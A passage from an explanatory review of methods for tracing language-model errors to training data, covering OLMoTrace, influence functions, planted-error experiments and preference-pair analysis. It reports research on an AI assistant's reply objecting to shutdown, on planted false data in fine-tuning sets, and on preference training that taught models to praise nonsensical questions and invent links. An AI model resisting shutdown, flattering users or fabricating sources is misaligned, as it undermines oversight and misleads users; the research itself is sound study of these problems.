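Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" when it announced Olmo 3. Liu and colleagues are more cautious about OLMoTrace, and warn users not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of a model's answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it.

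One of their examples is the true statement that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair, which OLMoTrace found in the training data. A small change to the example shows how a false statement can produce matches just as easily. Suppose the training text contains these two true sentences, in different documents:

- The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle.
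- The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris.

The model then answers, "The Space Needle was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris." The words "The Space Needle was built for the" match the first document, and "was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris" matches the second. If both matches pass the filter, OLMoTrace merges them because they overlap, and highlights the whole false sentence. Liu (2025) explains in Ai2's launch post, *Going beyond open data*, that a highlighted passage may not occur in full in any single document. A user who doesn't know this might conclude that the model copied the error from a document, although both documents are correct.

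Suppose the training data also contains a page with the false statement "Seattle's famous tower went up for the Paris exposition of 1889", and the model learned its answer from that page. The page shares no distinctive phrase with the answer, so OLMoTrace would miss it and show the same two true sentences. The highlights would therefore be the same whether the model learned the error from a false page or combined the true sentences incorrectly.

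Finding an output's wording in a relevant training document doesn't establish that the document caused the output. Establishing that requires retraining the model without the document, or estimating the document's effect with a method such as an influence function.

Matches are also very common. When Barmina and colleagues gave three fully open base models ordinary sentences to continue, the longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens. Human-written text can match too. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences taken from a public collection written by volunteers, 826 occurred in full in Olmo 3's pretraining text, in some cases perhaps because the collection was part of it. A match of a dozen words is therefore weak evidence, unless the words are unusual or contain the error itself.

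A match can still help a developer find the source of an error. Liu reports that OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Copying is a plausible explanation because the matching text contained the false claim and came from examples that teach the model how to answer. The post-training data is also small, at 1.7 million of the 3.2 billion documents. But the two models differ in size as well as in post-training data, so a correct answer from the larger one would not prove that the examples caused the error. Retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples would test this directly.

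An investigator can learn more by counting how often a phrase occurs. OLMoTrace shows at most ten passages for each match, but infini-gram can count every occurrence within milliseconds. If the false sentence occurs hundreds of times and the true one twice, the model is much more likely to have copied the error. If the false sentence never occurs, the model may have composed it or learned the claim from different wording.

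### Searching for the claim instead of the words

OLMoTrace was still available on Ai2's chat site in November 2026, and other researchers have built on it. Barmina and colleagues found that Ai2 had released only a program for querying the index, not the complete code for OLMoTrace. They rebuilt the search as SimpleTrace, which can process large batches of answers and ran about 19 times faster on Olmo 3's pretraining text. SimpleTrace merges overlapping matches only if the combined phrase also occurs in the training data, so it would not highlight the false sentence about the Space Needle as a single match.

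Barmina and colleagues tested SimpleTrace on 360 passages from training documents. It found the exact text of every passage and the original document for 357. Each of the other three passages appeared in more than ten documents, and the original was not among the ten that SimpleTrace retrieved. SimpleTrace reliably finds identical wording but misses paraphrases. SoftMatcha 2, another recent search tool, allows some words to differ.

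In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) search for related terms as well. They asked OLMo 2 32B about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from helping traumatized people. The model listed "symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace found parts of this sentence in documents about perfectionism, the mental health of doctors, and the effects of nicotine and caffeine. The words matched, but these documents would do little to help a reader check the claim about vicarious trauma.

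Ruckdeschel and colleagues split the model's paragraph into eleven claims, such as "Symptoms of vicarious trauma can include depression". For each claim, a language model suggested related terms, including "compassion fatigue" as another name for vicarious trauma. InfiniSearch then used infini-gram to find documents in which two of these terms occur close together, and smaller models ranked the documents by how well they fitted the claim.

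When the researchers added OLMoTrace's documents to these rankings, the best of them ranked 84.5th on average, and none ranked higher than 46th. InfiniSearch had found the top document for each claim through a related term. Not all of these top documents are convincing evidence, though. For the claim that burnout can be a symptom, the top excerpt only mentions experiences that can reduce the effects of burnout. InfiniSearch also returned irrelevant documents further down the list, such as one about concussions.

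The comparison covers a single answer, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. The system is much slower than OLMoTrace. On a collection of 33 billion tokens, less than a hundredth the size of OLMo 2's training data, finding the candidate documents took a median of 33 seconds per query. Still, this kind of search is better suited to tracing false statements. It could find the page about "Seattle's famous tower", which an exact search would miss. If it finds no document that makes the false claim, the model is less likely to have copied the error, though the search may have used the wrong terms.

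### A test with known sources

Researchers can measure how often a search finds the right source only if they know the source, and for ordinary web text they usually don't. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), at Microsoft, solved this problem in *DataDignity* by inventing the facts. They had language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and ideas that don't exist. After removing near-duplicates and articles whose titles seemed to refer to something real, they had 3,537 articles, which they called FakeWiki. They further trained nine open-weight chat models on FakeWiki and asked them five short questions about each article. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly learned the fact from FakeWiki.

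Li and colleagues also wrote other versions of each article. Some gave the same facts in different words and counted as correct sources. Others were decoys that kept the name, topic and style of the original but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A search that matches only on topic will rank the decoys highly.

The researchers first tried eleven ordinary search methods. Most of these turn texts into lists of numbers and look for documents whose numbers are close to those of the answer, or of the question and answer together. They then tested two methods of their own.

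SteerFuse, the simpler of the two, also uses the inside of the model. It has the model read each document *D* and averages the resulting activations into a direction *v<sub>D</sub>*. It then scores the document for an answer with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>m</sub>* by

cos(*W*<sub>*y*<sub>1</sub></sub> + … + *W*<sub>*y<sub>m</sub>*</sub>, *v<sub>D</sub>*),

where *W<sub>y</sub>* is the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce token *y*. A high score suggests that steering the model towards the document would make the answer more probable. SteerFuse combines this score with an ordinary text search.

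Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel, a small neural network, to score the correct source of an answer above unrelated documents and decoys. They used answers covering 80 percent of the articles for training and the rest for testing.

The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models. The researchers used plain questions and four kinds of altered wording that make the source harder to recognize.

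| Questions | Best ordinary search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Altered (average of four kinds) | 32.7 | 35.5 | 46.0 |
| All five kinds | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The comparison favors ordinary search, since Li and colleagues picked the best of the eleven methods separately for each model and type of question. Even so, search missed the source of nearly half the answers to plain questions, in a collection that is tiny compared with real training data. On the hardest type of altered question, all the methods found the source of less than 18 percent of answers.

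Li and colleagues found that a method that compares the overall wording of two texts identified the source at most 0.1 percent of the time for the two largest models. This result does not apply to OLMoTrace, which they did not test. When the method compares a short answer with a long article, the rest of the article lowers the match score, whereas OLMoTrace searches for the answer's exact words anywhere in the article.

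The scores also overstate how well the methods separate sources from decoys. A search counts as a success if a correct source is anywhere in the top ten, even if a decoy ranks first. An investigator would still have to read the documents to find the one that contains the fact.

ScoringModel would be difficult to use on real training data. Li and colleagues trained it on thousands of answers whose sources they knew because they had invented the articles, and nobody has a similar set of answers with known sources for the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2. SteerFuse needs no such examples, but it has to run the model on every document in advance. Its combination of activations and text search also improved on the better of the two alone by only 2.0 percentage points.

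Li and colleagues say that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". False answers raise a further problem because the benchmark always counts the article behind the question as the correct source. If a model confuses two invented people and gives the second person's birthplace when asked about the first, the article about the second may have caused the error. A method that identified that article would be right, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

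## Estimating the influence of individual training documents

A search can find a training page that gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June, but it can't show whether the model would have answered differently without that page. Retraining without the page would show this, but it would cost millions of dollars for a model like Olmo 3 Think 32B. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate what retraining would show. Frank Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They require the model's weights and the text of the documents being examined. In tests so far, they have been better at identifying the kind of text that shaped an answer than at finding the document that states it.

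### From leaving out one example to a formula

Training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. The loss *L*(*z*) of an example *z* is low if the model gives its text a high probability. Now suppose we change the weight of one example by a small amount *ε*, so that training minimizes

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*z<sub>i</sub>*) + *ε* *L*(*z*).

At *ε* = 0 this is ordinary training. At *ε* = −1/*n* the added term cancels *z*'s share of the average, which is the same as leaving *z* out. An influence function measures how the best parameters change as *ε* moves slightly from 0, and extrapolates that change linearly to −1/*n*.

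At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, whatever the value of *ε*. Differentiating this condition at *ε* = 0 gives

*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

To get the effect on a particular answer, let *q* be the question together with the answer the model gave. Multiplying the movement of the parameters by −1/*n* and by the slope of the loss on *q* gives the estimated rise in that loss after the removal of *z*:

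(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

If the result is positive, the answer would become less likely without *z*, so *z* supported it. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every document, so researchers usually drop it when ranking documents.

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how the loss on the training example would change if each parameter rose slightly, and ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the answer. When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* also made the answer more likely. The Hessian *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. In steep directions, removing one example moves the parameters only a little, because a larger move would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The inverse *H*<sup>−1</sup> therefore shrinks the effect in steep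 directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single parameter *m* and always predicts *m*. If we train it on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(*m* − *x*)², *m* converges to their mean, 4. Without the 10, it would converge to 2.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative is 1. We want the change in the prediction itself, so we replace ∇*L*(*q*) with 1. The estimated change is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a prediction of 2.5, while the exact value is 2.

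To see why, we can solve this model exactly for any weight:

*m*(*ε*) = (4 + 10*ε*)/(1 + *ε*).

At *ε* = −¼ this gives 2. The slope of the curve rises from 6 at *ε* = 0 to 10.7 at *ε* = −¼ as the 10 loses weight, so a straight line with slope 6 gives a change of only −1.5. The formula also uses a Hessian that includes the example we are removing. Without the 10, three examples contribute to the curvature instead of four. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining three quarters of the curvature gives the correct change of −2.

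In this model the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with a million examples the error would be negligible. The error may be larger in a language model with billions of parameters. A rare fact can depend on a combination of parameters that hardly any other text affects, so one document may supply much of the curvature in that direction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that influence functions often underestimate the true change in models with many parameters, and proposes a quick correction.

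### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because developers stop training before it converges and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. If the loss is completely flat in any direction, *H* has no inverse. Researchers can make *H* invertible by adding a small constant to the curvature, but they are then no longer estimating the effect of leaving an example out.

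Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept that influence estimates match real retraining poorly. They interpret the estimates as a measure of roughly how the finished model would change if one adjusted it for a single example while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their original values. Their estimates match this local effect well, but they did not test how closely it matches the effect of actual training. They expect the method to miss large reorganizations, such as the formation of complex circuits during training.

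Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one document can mislead. Random variation between training runs can exceed that effect. If ten websites give the same wrong birthday, removing any one of them has almost no effect because the other nine remain, and adding up the ten individual effects does not reveal the effect of removing all ten.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, too many entries for any computer to store. The method also requires a gradient for every training document. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining itself. Researchers reduce the storage and compute required in several ways.

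Gradient similarity takes the least computation. It ignores curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly. This is justified in its own right, because one training step of size *η* on *z* changes the loss on *q* by about −*η* ∇*L*(*q*)<sup>⊤</sup>∇*L*(*z*). The TracIn method adds up these products over several checkpoints. A few documents with very large gradients can dominate the results, so researchers often scale all gradients to the same size and compare only their directions.

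EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately, using two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 2,304 inputs and 2,304 outputs, the full table would have 28 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 10.6 million in total. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the MLP layers and a fraction of the pretraining text. The E refers to a correction that Sindlinger and colleagues found to make little difference, so they used the plain version, K-FAC.

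*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method developed at Google DeepMind. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then corrects for curvature, reduces the weight of components that all the test questions share, such as those for a common template, and scales the gradients to the same size. Because the compressed gradients can be stored and reused for every new question, the researchers could search all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on, using an 87-terabyte index.

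### Finding documents that state a fact

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned a model on sentences stating facts it did not know, then tested which methods could pick out those sentences. On real facts, BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, did better than every method that used the model. Methods that used the model's gradients were more competitive on made-up facts, where matching words helped less because an entity could appear as "entity-4" in one place and "IV-entity" in another.

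This benchmark used small sets of candidates that always included a correct sentence. Chang and colleagues found that an older gradient method, TRAK, scored 0.401 when each question came with 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. A score of 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first.

They then tested TrackStar and other methods on the full training text of their model, using 5,415 facts. They used a separate model to check whether a passage stated the fact. The last column of the table shows the average increase in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

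| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (compares texts by meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without its main curvature correction | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| The same, also without equal scaling | 1.5% | 0.04% |

A keyword search, which doesn't need the model, is therefore better for finding passages that state a fact. Still, TrackStar searched 365 million candidate passages and found a supporting one for about half of the facts.

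Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents by influence. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. The larger model got more obscure questions, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so the gap doesn't show that influence functions work less well on larger models. The sample may also have lacked the documents that answer some questions. The researchers chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong, but the percentages cover right and wrong answers together.

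### Whether influential documents have to state the fact

Chang and colleagues respond to such results by arguing that a document can influence an answer without stating it, and that documents that do state the answer may not have much influence. Their evidence is the last column of the table, where TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for those that TrackStar chose.

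Grosse and colleagues give other reasons to expect a difference. They traced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal tells the crew that it is sorry they cannot stay. Influence was also spread over many texts, and it fell almost to zero when a text had the key phrases in the opposite order. A sentence that gives the date before the name could therefore be a perfect match in a keyword search for a false birthday, yet have contributed almost nothing to the model's error.

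However, the extra training step favours TrackStar, because the effect of one step is approximately the product of the two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar uses to rank the passages. The test also measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early, so that the passages stating them have only small gradients by the end. If so, a passage could rank low even though the model learned a fact from it.

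Some highly ranked passages are also mistakes. For the correct answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage was a podcast page about comics. The difference between passages that influence an answer and passages that state the fact therefore explains only part of TrackStar's lower score. The gap narrows as models grow and train on more text, which suggests that better models rely more on passages that state the fact.

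### What influenced 1,592 wrong answers

Chang and colleagues also traced the wrong answers that their model gave to 1,592 of the questions. For 28.5 percent of these, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were right in another sense. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the test expected "comedian", and it placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the test expected Australia, though both countries have a Victoria Park. The share of wrong answers that this method can trace to copied errors must therefore be below 28.5 percent.

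Far more often, the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer. For example, the model's answer for the language of "Présent" was English, when the expected answer was French. One of the most influential passages repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" with varying lists of languages. That passage may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language, even though nothing in it is false. Names can have a similar effect. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, so the answer may have been a guess from the first name.

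These examples fit the account of confabulation as an answer assembled from patterns, and they give an investigator specific texts to test by retraining.

### A test with sentences known to matter

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their deletion experiments to test influence functions against text that a model is known to have needed. They trained each pair of models from the same initial weights, one on all the text and one without the matching sentences. They tested influence functions only on facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, which left 52 facts for the openly licensed text and 261 for Wikipedia.

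For each of these facts, the researchers ranked both the sentences they had removed and 5 million of the remaining ones. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients. To isolate the fact itself, they subtracted a sentence's influence on a wrong statement, such as "Paris is in Germany", from its influence on the right one, "Paris is in France".

In most comparisons, the removed sentences had higher scores on average than the others, so the methods detect something relevant. The results for individual facts were weaker. For the openly licensed text, at best 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names in the fact, and for Wikipedia, 26 percent. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind and gradient similarity last. K-FAC did best on grammar, where results were often better than on facts, with up to 86 percent correct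 for phrases such as "there are few cars".

BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, the reverse of Chang and colleagues' result. Subtracting the incorrect statement's score from the correct statement's score explains much of this. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after subtraction BM25 scores any sentence about France almost as highly as one that also mentions Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

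They also examined what else K-FAC ranked highly for the Wikipedia model. Of the top ten sentences, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two names and 19 percent mentioned both. Some contained the right relation with the wrong country, such as "capital of" with "Germany". Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent and overlapped with these groups. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

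The low percentages therefore have two causes. Sentences with only one name counted as misses, although the researchers had removed many of these too and some probably helped the model learn the fact. The fragments look like a fault of the method. The two models in each pair also processed their text in different orders, and the researchers trained each only once, so some facts may have disappeared by chance. The test covers correct answers from small models, and a false answer with no single source would probably be harder to trace.

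### Scores that target the false part of an answer

Most of the words in a false answer may be unobjectionable. In "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June", an ordinary influence score also rewards documents that made the name or the phrase "was born on" more likely. A contrastive score removes this shared part:

*C*(*z*) = *I*(*z*, false answer) − *I*(*z*, correct answer),

where *I* is the influence score. A general page about Kalai supports both answers about equally and gets a score near zero, while a page with the wrong date stands out. The investigator has to know the correct answer, or at least choose a suitable alternative.

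*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) tested this idea by planting errors in a collection of news summaries, for example by replacing "England" with "China". *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with larger models. The researchers altered about 2 percent of 204,054 training examples, using four such swaps, and fine-tuned three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They then compared 50 summaries that contained the planted error with 50 that did not.

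Averaged over all models and swaps, 25 percent of the 500 examples ranked highest by the plain contrastive score contained the relevant error, compared with 44 percent for BM25. Wu and colleagues raised the contrastive score's share to 68 percent by averaging scores over several checkpoints and subtracting the score each example had before fine-tuning, since the original model already had its own associations with England and China. The subtraction mattered more. Without it, the share for one model and swap fell from 71 to 16 percent.

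This is good evidence that contrastive scores can trace a repeated error in fine-tuning data, if someone has kept the model from before fine-tuning. An investigator has much less evidence from a single wrong birthday than from 50 examples of the same mistake. For an error from pretraining, the earlier model is either an intermediate checkpoint or random weights, which have no associations to subtract.

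In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced parameter gradients with a much smaller record of each example, which takes up 14 kilobytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method, RepT, records the model's activations at the last token of the question and how the activations at the first token of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then ranks training examples by how similar their records are to the record for the false answer.

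To test RepT, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 with a planted error. In one version, "Na", the symbol for sodium, replaced "Ag", the symbol for silver, and in another "Korea" replaced "Canada". The models then repeated the error in 78 to 87 percent of answers to related questions. Of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest, 88 to 98 percent contained the error, compared with 28 to 43 percent for a standard influence function and 10 percent expected by chance. RepT can also mark individual words. In a sentence about a Roman coin "minted from nearly pure Na", it highlighted "Na".

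These figures probably overstate how well RepT identifies causes. The planted examples were all about silver or all about Canada, while the ordinary ones were general instructions, so a method could succeed just by recognizing the topic. The researchers did not include BM25, which might also have found the examples easily. A harder test would add correct sentences about silver, like the decoys in the FakeWiki experiment, and check whether RepT ranks them below the false ones.

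In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers reverse the calculation. They take two copies of the model and train one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely, for ten steps each. They then measure the loss on every training document under both copies and score the document by

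|*L*(*z*, *θ*<sub>−</sub>) − *L*(*z*, *θ*<sub>+</sub>)|,

where *θ*<sub>−</sub> and *θ*<sub>+</sub> are the parameters of the two copies. The influence formula helps explain why this can work. *H* is symmetric, so swapping the document and the answer leaves the score unchanged. The method needs no gradient for each document, but it has to run both copies on all the documents again for every new answer.

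Berdoz and colleagues tested their method on a small model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts. They measured how much one training step on the highest-ranked passages changed the probability of a generated sentence, in either direction. With the top three passages, the change was 101 percent of the original probability for their method, 91 percent for BM25 and 6 percent for TrackStar. With only the top passage, BM25 did best. TrackStar had done best in a similar test by Chang and colleagues, but Berdoz and colleagues left out its adjustment for shared components and used a much smaller model.

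The researchers also retrained a model on literary texts after removing the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss on the generated sentences the most. This is the most direct kind of evidence, but it covers only four sentences, none of them chosen because it was false. Another drawback for tracing errors is that the score uses an absolute value, so a page with Kalai's correct birthday, which made the false answer less likely, could rank as highly as a page that caused it.

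### Using influence functions on a fully open model

Outside researchers can now apply these methods to Olmo 3 because its training text is public. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty looked for the sources of the model's social reasoning. They estimated the influence of 5.68 million documents and combined the estimates by category. Literature and other writing about personal relationships stood out as influential. To check this, they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, and its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents.

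This approach is better for tracing an ability that depends on a whole category of text than for tracing a single wrong fact. The sample covered less than half a percent of the 1.26 billion documents, so it would very probably miss the one page with a wrong birthday. If each document needed as much storage as a passage in TrackStar's index, an index of the full collection would take up about 300 terabytes. An investigator with less storage could calculate influence only for documents found by a keyword search, but would miss influential texts that share no words with the answer.

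An outsider could in principle use DeepSeek-V3's public weights to calculate an influence score for any suspicious web page. The gradient of a page depends only on its text and the model, so even a page that DeepSeek never used would get a score. A high score would mean that training on the page makes the false birthday more likely, but only DeepSeek's records could show whether the model had trained on it.

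## Tracing errors to preference and fine-tuning data

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so developers can repeat it with much less computation. Dolci, the collection that Ai2 used to post-train Olmo 3, contains 259,922 preference pairs for the model's Instruct version. Several groups ran retraining tests on data of this kind in 2026. They mostly studied habits, such as giving links to web pages that don't exist and praising questions that make no sense, rather than single false facts.

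### How preference pairs teach unintended habits

A preference pair shows which answer was preferred but not why. The chosen answer may be more accurate than the rejected one, but it may also be longer, friendlier and full of links. Training can reward any of these differences, whether or not it was the reason for the choice.

Preference training tries to increase the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. For any given reward, one can calculate which model balances these two aims best. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, build their analysis on this result:

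*π*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* before preference training, and *r* is the reward. The number *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is a sum of parts, such as one for detail and one for links, each part multiplies the probability by its own factor.

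Suppose a model can answer a request for advice in four ways, detailed or short and with or without links. In every preference pair, the chosen answer is detailed and has links, while the rejected one is short and has none. The pairs might then show that detail and links together add 1 to the reward, but not how much each adds alone. The table gives the probability of each answer in percent, with *β* = 0.5. If detail adds the whole 1, it multiplies the probability by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If detail and links add half each, each multiplies it by *e*, or about 2.7.

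| Answer | Before training | Reward for detail only | Reward split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, no links | 40 | 76 | 52 |
| Detailed, with links | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Short, no links | 50 | 13 | 24 |
| Short, with links | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| All answers with links | 10 | 11 | 24 |

Both versions of the reward fit the pairs equally well, because both give the chosen answer an advantage of 1. Yet the share of answers with links hardly changes under one and more than doubles under the other. Telling which version is right would require different pairs, such as ones in which the chosen answer is detailed but has no links. Neither version of the reward depends on whether the links work.

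The formula also implies that preference training, like reinforcement learning, can only strengthen habits that the model already shows occasionally, since a probability of zero stays at zero. When Bhalla and colleagues planted habits in a model to test their methods, they replaced about 5 percent of the preference pairs. They also rewrote about 5 percent of the SFT answers, because otherwise the habits would have been too rare to strengthen without damaging the model. One planted habit was making sweeping claims without any sign of doubt. Another was mentioning goblins, similar to a habit that OpenAI had found in its own models.

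### Finding what separates chosen from rejected answers

Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, examines preference pairs before the model trains on them:

1. The researchers run both answers of each pair through the model as it stands after SFT, and record which sparse autoencoder features are active in each answer.
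2. They group features that tend to be active together. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 814 groups, each standing roughly for one concept.
3. They sort the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won.
4. For each cluster, they measure how much more each concept appears in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the average for the rest of the data.
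5. They keep only the differences that point in the same direction in both halves of the data. A language model then labels the clusters so that people can browse them.

In the fourth step, every pair gets a score for each concept:

*u* = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the group.

A feature counts as active if it occurs on more than 1 percent of an answer's tokens. If four of a concept's ten features are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, the score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If the scores average 0.3 in one cluster and 0.1 elsewhere, the difference is 0.2, and the pairs in that cluster favour the concept unusually strongly. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because chosen answers might be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind.

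A second version of the method starts from the prompts and looks for types of questions, such as physics questions, for which the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after preference training. The predictions for whole concepts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). For concepts tied to a particular type of prompt, they accounted for 58 percent. Many of these prompt types make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

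An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test favoured the method because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the researchers used sparse autoencoder features both to make the predictions and to measure the changes. The method also predicts concepts rather than errors. A developer can use it to predict that a model will give more links, but someone still has to check whether the links work. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an article for a general audience, advertises the method as part of Silico, the company's product for model developers. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in these results, though the paper also reports where its fixes failed.

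### Invented links and praise for nonsense

The prompt-based version pointed to four narrow habits that a model might learn from Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues tested for each habit with 100 prompts, before and after preference training, then tried to prevent it by removing suspicious pairs or adjusting the reward. The last column of the table shows the best result from these attempts.

| Habit | Before preference training | After | After, with the best fix |
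|---|---|---|---|
| Links that lead nowhere (number) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| An unwanted type of fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

To test the links, the researchers asked for reliable information on sensitive subjects and used a program to check whether each link in the answers led to a page. Some links could have failed for technical reasons, but the researchers also inspected links by hand and found almost all were invented. In one Dolci pair, a user asks for resources on the stigma of unemployment. The chosen answer lists studies with links to journal archives, while the rejected answer lists agencies without links. Goodfire concludes that the model learned what helpfulness looks like to a rater.

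The researchers then removed 9,732 pairs, or 3.75 percent of Dolci, because their chosen answers contained links. After retraining, the model still produced 354 links that led nowhere, so the removal prevented only about 15 percent of the increase. Adjusting the reward helped even less. Perhaps the model learned from the remaining pairs to write longer answers that look more authoritative, and added links as part of that style. In that case, searching Dolci for links would miss most of the cause.

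The physics test used questions with meaningless equations, and GPT-5.5 rated how much each answer praised the question. In one Dolci pair that includes such praise, a user complains that the usual definitions of a photon explain nothing. The rejected answer gives another such definition. The chosen answer calls the complaint "profoundly valid" and then promises a clear, physically grounded explanation. A judge could reasonably prefer the chosen answer for its explanation, but training on the pair can also reward the praise.

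On a set of 15 tests, general sycophancy was already high before preference training and hardly changed afterward, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change in physics answers. The fixes only partly reduced this praise, and the improvement was statistically significant only for the links. For the benchmark names, removing the relevant cluster of pairs left the figure slightly higher, at 28 percent.

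The fan fiction suggests one reason such fixes fail. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. The model had probably learned the genre there, and preference pairs about other kinds of fan fiction could then strengthen it. An investigator who looked only at preference pairs would have missed most of the relevant data.

### Tracing a loss of safety to preference pairs

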